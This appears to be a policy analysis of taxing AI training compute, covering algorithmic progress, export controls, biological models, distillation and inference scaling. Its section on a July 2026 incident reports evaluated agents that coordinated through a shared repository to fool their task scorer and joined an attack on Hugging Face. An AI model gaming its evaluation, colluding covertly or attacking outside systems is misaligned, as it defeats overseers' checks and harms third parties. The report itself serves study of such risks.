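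Other methods, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a design that activates only part of a network for each token. It might save 10% of compute in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale might drop it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found signs that scale-dependent methods account for most past progress. They trained small networks with and without various innovations, then extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs. They estimate that methods became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data, both scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run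 of only 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period might be about 20-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, both by keeping developers from using such methods and by making them harder to discover. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from their experiments, in which the largest networks had about 29 million weights. It also depends heavily on how well the older LSTM design would have scaled, which few researchers have studied.

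The effect on today's frontier may be smaller. Davidson notes that growth in training runs inflates a year's measured efficiency gain only by the amount runs grew that year. In the previous section's invented example, holding runs at their 2025 size cut the year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which is about a quarter less progress on a logarithmic scale. Davidson guesses that the real effect is small.

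Developers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting limit on compute could steer research towards methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett thinks strong caps might have the same effect. This kind of progress would undermine a tax the most, because a developer could reach dangerous capability with a small run and owe almost nothing. But this shift in research would take time and depend on developers expecting the tax to last. If they expected the next government to repeal it, they would mainly delay their large runs.

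### Replacing experiments with researchers

If experiments become more expensive, a developer can hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the ratio of compute to researchers changes when their relative price changes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data on wages, chip rental prices, headcounts and training compute from 2014 to 2024. Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, doubling the price of compute relative to wages would cut compute per researcher to about a sixth, and researchers would replace most of the lost experiments with careful thought.

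The second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

In the second model, though, the pace of research depends on how many experiments near the frontier a developer can afford. If a tax halved both the size of the final run and the research budget, that number would not change. Research would slow only if developers cut experiments more deeply than final runs, which a tax on experiments alone might cause but a uniform tax would not necessarily.

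Neither figure deserves much weight. The sample has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of each developer's training compute. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The later estimate for OpenAI, by contrast, puts most of its compute outside final runs.

### When AI systems do the research

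AI systems now do some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with access to internal data. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

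In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI is given too much credit for the company's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute deserves some of the credit. Allowing for it brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

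In this model, halving the compute for experiments slows progress by 27%, but doubling the research labour speeds it up by 46%, which more than makes up for the loss. AI labour is also much easier to double than human labour, and it runs on inference, which a training-compute tax doesn't cover. The tax would therefore make AI researchers cheaper relative to the experiments they run. Developers were already shifting toward AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

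AI labour has limits so far. In a METR test, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their gains were cheap at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure for the period since early 2025 is 9%, from a survey that probably overstates the gains, but they think the true figure is rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether limited compute would hold back such an acceleration, mainly because nobody knows whether useful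 experiments must grow in step with frontier runs. If they don't have to, algorithmic efficiency could rise very quickly even while training runs stayed the same size, and no plausible index would keep up.

### Chinese developers and American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because they made compute scarcer for Chinese developers but not for their rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

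Chinese developers have produced notable compute-saving work. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a simpler method of reinforcement learning. Its reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. In 2025 Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reported that it had trained models with about half the usual compute by replacing the standard optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, with one called Muon. Researchers in the United States had invented Muon, and Moonshot adapted it for large models.

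Some of the savings reflected the specific limits in the export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for China with slower links between chips to comply with the first round of rules. Its engineers then put great effort into managing the traffic between chips. They worked hardest on the quantity the rule restricted, as British car designers did with their narrow cylinders. A tax on operations would instead push engineers to reduce the number of operations.

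The scarcity of advanced chips didn't obviously put Chinese developers ahead in efficiency. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. More recently, Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

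Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute innovate faster. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Epoch guesses that the overall gaps between the US and China in compute and in capability have both stayed roughly constant, though the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. If so, efficiency has improved at about the same rate in both countries, or slightly faster in China, which makes a large effect of scarcity unlikely.

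Other influences could hide an effect of the controls or look like one. Chinese companies have smuggled chips and rented computing power through the cloud, so compute was less scarce than it was meant to be. They have also learned from stronger American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, which may cut the compute they need several-fold without any new method. Researchers also move between companies and publish their work, so a method developed under scarcity soon helps developers with plenty of chips. Barnett thinks the hardware already in China is enough for most current algorithmic research, in which case the controls would neither stop it nor do much to redirect it. The controls are therefore weak evidence about a tax, though they do suggest that scarce compute doesn't stop efficiency research.

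### Unused progress and sudden release

Limits on AI can also create an overhang, a stock of discoveries that developers have made but not used. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that this would happen under the common limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed if developers could not train a better model but kept improving their algorithms. Someone could leak or steal the discoveries, which would speed up other developers. If the limit ended or a company broke it, progress could catch up very quickly and might return close to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer limits on pretraining research as well as on pretraining runs. They note that almost every plan for slowing AI creates some kind of overhang.

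A tax with a fixed rate should create a much smaller overhang, because developers can still use any better method they find in their next run. The tax only makes the run smaller. In the simple case where doubling the price of compute halves every run, runs stay at half their untaxed size each year while algorithms keep improving. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, models would be about five months behind where they would have been without the tax. Repeal would let developers double their runs and make up those five months.

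By contrast, at the same rate of progress, a limit that froze capability for two years would leave a 36-fold efficiency gain unused. An indexed tax would have nearly the same effect. Suppose the tax starts equal to the price of compute and rises sixfold a year to keep pace with algorithms. After two years, compute would cost 37 times its untaxed price, and each run would be 1/37 of its untaxed size. Better methods would almost exactly offset the smaller runs, so capability would barely rise. Repeal would then allow runs 37 times larger with the latest methods, as long as developers had enough chips.

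| Policy, after two years | Jump in effective compute if it ends |
|---|---|
| Tax at a fixed rate that doubles the price | 2-fold |
| Tax indexed to sixfold yearly progress | 37-fold |
| Limit that freezes capability | 36-fold |

If the tax had reduced demand for chips for years, chipmakers would have built fewer of them, and developers could not scale up 37-fold at once. But unless the tax also covered inference, many of the chips would exist anyway to serve users, and developers could switch them to training.

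The methods that the tax encouraged would also still be available after repeal, and they could spread to other countries. A developer in a country without the tax could combine them with untaxed compute and train a stronger model than before. Secrecy might slow this down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a frontier developer's innovations may not spread, because its data is private or because a method works only with its own hardware and software. But secrets don't always last long. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and that several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months.

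According to Larsen and colleagues, an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained by the delay, and some limits might end gradually or never. An indexed tax could also be phased out gradually. If the government halved the price of compute every six months until the tax was gone, undoing a 37-fold increase would take more than two and a half years, and developers would never face a single large jump. But they would have a reason to postpone each large run until the next cut.

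## Dangerous models trained with little compute

Some models could do great harm even though training them takes little compute, so adjusting the tax as algorithms improve would not make it match the danger they pose. Some of these models learn from DNA and proteins instead of text. Others are trained on a stronger model's answers or adapted from a model whose weights are already public.

### Models that learn from DNA and proteins

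A biological design model learns from genetic or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. It can predict the effect of a mutation or propose new sequences, which helps researchers develop drugs and vaccines. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people could also use such models to design pathogens or toxins, or to change a sequence slightly so that safety screening misses it. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

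One of the largest is Evo 2, which was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate the training compute of Evo 2 and several other models. The table adds two hypothetical models for comparison and uses the simplified tax rate of $1 per 10^18 operations.

| Model | Learned from | Training operations | Tax |
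|---|---|---|---|
| Small biological model (invented) | DNA or proteins | 10^20 | $100 |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | $600,000 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | $1.07 million |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | $2.25 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly text | 3.28 × 10^24 | $3.28 million |
| Frontier language model (invented) | Mostly text | 10^26 | $100 million |

The tax on the small model is a millionth of the tax on the frontier model, so both can match expected harm only if the frontier model's expected harm is a million times as great. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, the frontier model's $100 million tax corresponds to a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, and the small model's $100 tax corresponds to one in 100 billion. Nobody knows enough to be confident that the risk is that low for a model that might help someone modify a virus.

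Small models are common in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models but gives compute figures for only the few where Epoch AI could find them, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. The tax would be ten cents at the bottom of that range. Epoch AI thinks biological models are held back more by a shortage of good data than of compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that the models' growth slowed markedly after 2021, so the tax on them may also stay small.

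The most systematic risk assessment comes from the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They selected 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools from a pool of 1,131 and rated each on its misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 were rated amber. Several red tools can help predict mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index* that more than 60% of the red tools are open source. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* notes that the index doesn't name the tools, so outsiders can't check whether the red ones used more training compute than the others.

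These ratings are expert judgements, and they don't measure how much a tool would help an attacker. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a post on LessWrong, argues that few published studies directly measure the dangerous abilities of biological models. It adds that larger biological models don't consistently outperform smaller ones. It also concedes that even powerful ones may add little to the risk of catastrophe if laboratory skill and equipment remain the main barriers.

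Training data also affects how dangerous a model is. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. When testers tried to generate human viral proteins with it, the results were effectively random. A version also trained on those viruses might be much more dangerous, yet it would owe about the same tax. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that outsiders can't easily judge a model's abilities if its training data is proprietary or under state control.

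Biological models probably account for a small part of today's catastrophic risk, because an attacker would still have to turn a design into a working pathogen. Their share could grow as AI agents improve. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how an agent could choose a biological tool, operate it and interpret the results for someone without the expertise. The tax would apply to training the agent, so it would cover part of the risk from using agents and biological models together.

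### Students of stronger models

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers, and sometimes the written reasoning, of a stronger model called the teacher. The teacher's developer has already spent compute and research finding out how to produce good answers, and the student copies the results without repeating that work.

Training a student model to copy a teacher takes few operations. A student the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight for each token, one training pass over 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers takes about 2.2 × 10^21 operations. That adds about $2,200 to a tax bill of $3.3 million, most of which comes from the pretraining the student still needs. The tax doesn't cover generating the answers, because that is inference.

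In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object that the companies evaded regional restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company extracted.

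The agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

The design of a compute tax depends partly on how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. If most of it did, American developers could restore much of the link between compute and capability by blocking distillation. But DeepSeek also developed its own compute-saving methods, so distillation can't be the whole explanation, and if better algorithms account for more of the progress, blocking distillation would leave that link mostly broken.

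A tax would also make distillation more attractive. Suppose a developer could reach a given capability either with 10^26 operations of its own or with 10^25 operations and a teacher model's answers. Distilling would save it $90 million in tax, unless the rules counted some of the teacher model's compute.

The copied abilities that the agencies list are mostly commercial, including legal work, customer service and software engineering. Software engineering is the closest to a dangerous capability, because it overlaps with hacking. Whether students also inherit the more dangerous abilities, and how much of the teacher's caution they lose, is mostly guesswork. Students are usually less capable than their teachers, so distillation probably accounts for little of the risk from entirely new abilities. It could account for much more of the risk from misuse, especially when a company publishes a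 student's weights.

### Adapting a published model

People can adapt an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of its original cost. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2023 that a model could cost tens of millions of dollars to train and a few hundred to modify. Most adaptation is ordinary research. About one in five of the biological models in Epoch AI's catalogue started from an existing model, and 58 of them started from the ESM-2 family of protein models.

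The work on Llama 2-Chat is strong evidence that people can cheaply remove a model's refusals. It is less clear how cheaply they can add an ability that the developer kept out of the training data. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training might undo Evo 2's protection, and the Frontier Model Forum expects that people could recover some filtered abilities. But the filtered language models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained resisted such attempts. The tax on the longest attempt would have been about $12, so it would not have deterred anyone.

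The risk from these adaptations depends mainly on the strongest published model. Removing a safeguard exposes abilities the model already has, and the developer may have paid tax on the training that produced them. But Zakaria notes that nobody can recall a model after its release. Published models therefore accumulate, and a tax on new training runs doesn't reduce the danger from those already available.

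### A higher rate for biological data

The US government once tried to correct for the low compute of biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the second threshold is a thousand times lower. The administration was also worried enough about biological weapons to order studies of how AI might help people make them (Federal Register, 2023). A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed the biological models of the time. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) judged controls on compute impractical for most of these models because they use so little of it.

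Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that only xTrimo clearly exceeded the lower threshold, though more than a dozen models came within a factor of ten of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A tax could copy the order by charging biological models 1,000 times the ordinary rate, or $1,000 per 10^18 operations. The hypothetical small model would then owe $100,000, and Evo 2 would owe $2.25 billion. Evo 2's charge would be right only if the model added about a one-in-4,400 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is hard to believe because its developers removed the most worrying data. A rate high enough to matter for the smallest models would probably end research on the largest. Universities, which produce most of the publicly documented biological models, could not pay these bills.

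A developer could also avoid the higher rate by adding text. xTrimo was trained on 1 trillion protein tokens, so adding slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of text would make its data no longer primarily biological. This would double the size of the run but cut the tax from $600 million to about $1.2 million. The extra compute would cost only a few million dollars, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that a run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns that developers can easily manipulate definitions based on the share of biological data. Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, falls outside such a definition without any manipulation, because its training data included proteins but was mostly text.

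Charging each operation according to the data it processes would stop this. xTrimo's developer would still owe $600 million for the protein tokens, plus about $600,000 for the text. But most biological data is harmless. In UniProtKB, a large public protein database, 97% of entries come from cellular organisms and 2% from viruses, only some of which are known pathogens.

The tax office could apply the higher rate only to data about dangerous pathogens, which would spare Evo 2 and most medical research. But the taxed runs could be very small. The tax on adapting a published model with 10^19 operations on such data would be $10,000 instead of $10, which an attacker could easily afford. No one knows how well models can learn about pathogens from related but harmless organisms, and if they learn a lot that way, a tax on pathogen data would miss much of the danger. If the tax office has to judge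 which data is dangerous, counting operations as well adds little, and controlling access to the data directly would be simpler. Guerra, quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), proposes tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse.

### Covering the gap with other rules

A training-compute tax doesn't have to price every danger. Loss of control is likely to appear first in the most capable general models, because escaping human control requires planning and acting over long periods. A protein model that only proposes sequences can't do that. General models are also becoming useful in biology. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a study by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, frontier models consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical steps. Results were mixed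 on creative tasks, and no model could automate the whole process. If general models eventually replace specialised ones, a tax on large runs would cover more of the biological risk.

This argument is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. The largest models may reach a dangerous ability first, but smaller models trained on their outputs can gain it later, so a tax on the largest models would give more time to prepare other defences.

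In biology, those defences can work at the laboratory stage. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that an attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out the work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, no matter which model designed them or how little compute it used. The 2023 order required agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy from suppliers that screen.

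These defences are incomplete. Excluding frontier language models, only 1.4% of the biological models in Epoch AI's catalogue have any documented safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that improved screening catches some dangerous sequences that AI has disguised, and that agents may bypass safeguards built into individual tools. In June 2026, campaigners were still calling for DNA screening to become mandatory.

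## How computing at the time of use moves risk outside the base

Training fixes a model's weights, but the model's performance also depends on how much computing power it uses when it runs. Inference scaling means using more computing power on each task to get better results, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. A training-compute tax doesn't cover this use, so developers and users can make a model more capable after the taxed stage.

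### Longer attempts, more attempts and better tools

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its *More compute, more capability* describes two ways to spend extra tokens on a task. A model can make one long attempt, which gives it room to explore and correct its mistakes, or many short ones, of which only one has to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably do so again.

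Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy in hacking because a break-in either works or fails. AISI found that extra tokens brought strong gains in coding, hacking and mathematics, but stopped helping within the usual budget on a healthcare benchmark.

Tools and teamwork can also improve a trained model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. They point out that once people know how to build such a system, the method spreads freely.

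Extra inference did little for early language models, but reinforcement learning made it more useful. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, scored higher on hard mathematics problems the longer it reasoned. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a model without such reasoning would have needed about ten times the training compute to match the early reasoning models on some benchmarks.

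The gains now extend to long, practical tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In another AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attempted simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

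### One model at two budgets

AISI measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one recent frontier model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 4 hours.

AISI doesn't give the model's training compute, so the table assumes 10^26 operations. The inference estimate also assumes that the model uses 37 billion weights for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and performs two operations per weight, a third as many as in training.

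| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Training tax | $100 million | $100 million |
| Inference for one attempt (operations, at most) | 1.9 × 10^17 | 3.7 × 10^18 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

The tax is the same in both columns. The longer attempt uses less than one 25-millionth of the operations that training did, so even taxing inference at the same rate would add less than $4. In AISI's March tests with the 50-million limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Almost any criminal group could afford that for a target it cared about.

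The budget also affects what safety tests reveal. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it. *The Inference Gap* argues that tests run at a fixed budget can miss abilities that appear with longer reasoning. If a government refunded part of the tax to developers whose models tested as safe, a small testing budget would make the refunds too large.

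### What Ord's argument means for a tax

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, considers a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times more inference. A regulator with a training-compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would miss it. Under a proportional tax at the simplified rate, its developer would owe $1 million, while the developer of the model trained with 10^27 operations would owe $1 billion.

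Ord expects people to use such large multiples at first on a few important tasks. This matters most for misuse. Someone who wants information about biological weapons may need only a few excellent answers, so the high cost of each answer is little protection. Inference scaling reduces other dangers. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, thieves who steal a model's weights still have to pay to run it, and they need a great many chips to use it widely.

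Ord doesn't recommend abandoning thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. One possible fix is a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, and a tax could apply a higher rate to those models. But Ord admits that this distinction would blur the clear boundary that makes training compute attractive, and a tax office would face the same problem.

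### How far inference can replace training

Ord earlier wrote that inference scaling could "derail" compute thresholds, and the October 2025 paper uses the word "complicate" instead. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote a reply to Ord during a fellowship at MIRI, thinks the evidence supports the milder view. MIRI is a research institute whose proposed international halt to the development of superintelligence relies on compute thresholds.

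On a benchmark of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Making up for a thousandfold difference in training compute would mean repeating this tenfold step three times, which would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens. Ord's figure of 10,000 falls within that range, so the two agree fairly well on the number of tokens needed. They differ over whether performance would keep improving up to that number. In Ruiloba Portilla's data it always levelled off, though generally at larger token budgets in newer models.

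The extra cost per answer matters most to a developer that sells many answers. Suppose a developer can train with 10^26 operations and produce an answer for 10 cents, or train with 10^25 and spend $1.40 on an answer of the same quality. The smaller run saves $90 million in tax, which pays for the extra inference on about 69 million answers. A company that expects to sell billions of answers would still choose the larger run, but a laboratory or government that wants only a few thousand would choose the smaller one and pay little tax on a capable model.

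More training also seems to make additional inference more productive on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every reasoning level and gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming benchmark. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests. AISI found that newer models benefit more from large budgets, which could reflect better training methods as well as more compute.

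There are exceptions. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights that matched OpenAI's o3-mini on the tasks tested by combining its attempts in a new way. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They accept that training still matters but expect rules aimed at individual models to achieve less over time.

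### Inference inside the laboratory

Ord separates inference for customers from inference that a developer uses to improve its next model. A developer could have a model reason at length about mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train a new model on them. The new model would learn to reach similar answers with less reasoning. The developer could then repeat the process with the new model.

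DeepMind used this approach to train AlphaGo Zero to play Go. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, searching through possible moves before choosing one. The next version learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days of training, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so search at the time of play added more than 2,000 points without further training. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

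It is unclear whether language models can improve through the same cycle. Ruiloba Portilla finds this the harder of Ord's arguments to dismiss, because the cost of producing good training data is falling quickly. The cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave factors of 27 and 32,000, so the speed is very uncertain.

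A training-compute tax could cover inference used to produce training data if its rules counted those operations. The EU's AI Act already counts them, according to Ord, but its duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the European market. A tax due at training would apply even if the developer never released the model, which would be an advantage if companies kept their strongest systems to themselves.

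Such a tax would not cover agents that write a company's code or operate its computers without producing training data. This use seems to be growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Outsiders can see little of what happens inside the companies, and even METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log internal and external inference separately.

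### Copies, task length and permissions

The risk from a model depends on how many copies run and for how long, as well as on how skilled each copy is. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten-million chance per hour of doing something seriously harmful. One agent working for 40 hours then has a 0.0004% chance of causing harm. A thousand agents working for 40 hours have a combined chance of about 0.4%, although no agent is more skilled than before. Doubling the length of their tasks would roughly double the risk. The damage would depend on the agents' permissions, since an agent confined to a test folder can do much less than one with the passwords to a company's servers.

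Developers can choose all three after training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents it assigns to parts of a task. A related model, Mythos 5.2, has the same capabilities, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. Fable's safeguards send many questions about hacking and biology to less capable models, so the two products can pose different risks.

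Using more inference for each copy of a model can mean running fewer copies. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. A developer could therefore use its chips to run a few very capable agents or many weaker ones, and it would pay the same training tax either way.

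The calculation for a thousand agents assumes they act independently. Goemans and colleagues warn that interacting agents can have a "collective capability" that tests of the model alone cannot predict. An incident in July 2026 showed how this can happen.

### The July 2026 break-in

On 8 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same repository. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of other agents in the repository and began leaving messages there.

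Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together on ways to fool the program that scored their tasks. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, so some details may be wrong.

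The harm occurred during OpenAI's own evaluation of the models, before OpenAI sold any of the agents' work to customers. A tax on sales to customers would also have missed the harm, unless the tax covered internal use. The training tax on these models would have been the same if OpenAI had run one agent instead of tens of thousands.

A government could still add the expected cost of such incidents to the training tax. The charge would be accurate only if training compute predicted how each developer would later run its models. Even a charge that was accurate on average would not reward developers for running their models more safely. Giving each agent a separate repository might have prevented the message board, but it would not have reduced OpenAI's training tax.

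## How large the tax must be to change developers' decisions

A tax equal to a government's estimate of a training run's external harm will change developers' plans only if it is large compared with the run's cost and the earnings they expect from it. At the frontier, those expected earnings now far exceed the cost of most single runs.

### What 10^26 operations cost

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, and a 100% tax would add another $140 million. The tax would equal 0.8% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16,956 million according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Price cuts on new models and contract discounts cost the company about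 $600 million of revenue in the same quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The answer depends on the chip, its price and how well the developer keeps it busy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

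Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts at tasks. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table applies the formula to 10^26 operations.

| Case | Useful operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost ($m) | 100% tax as share of Anthropic's quarterly revenue |
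|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4.0 × 10^14 | $2.00 | 139 | 0.8% |
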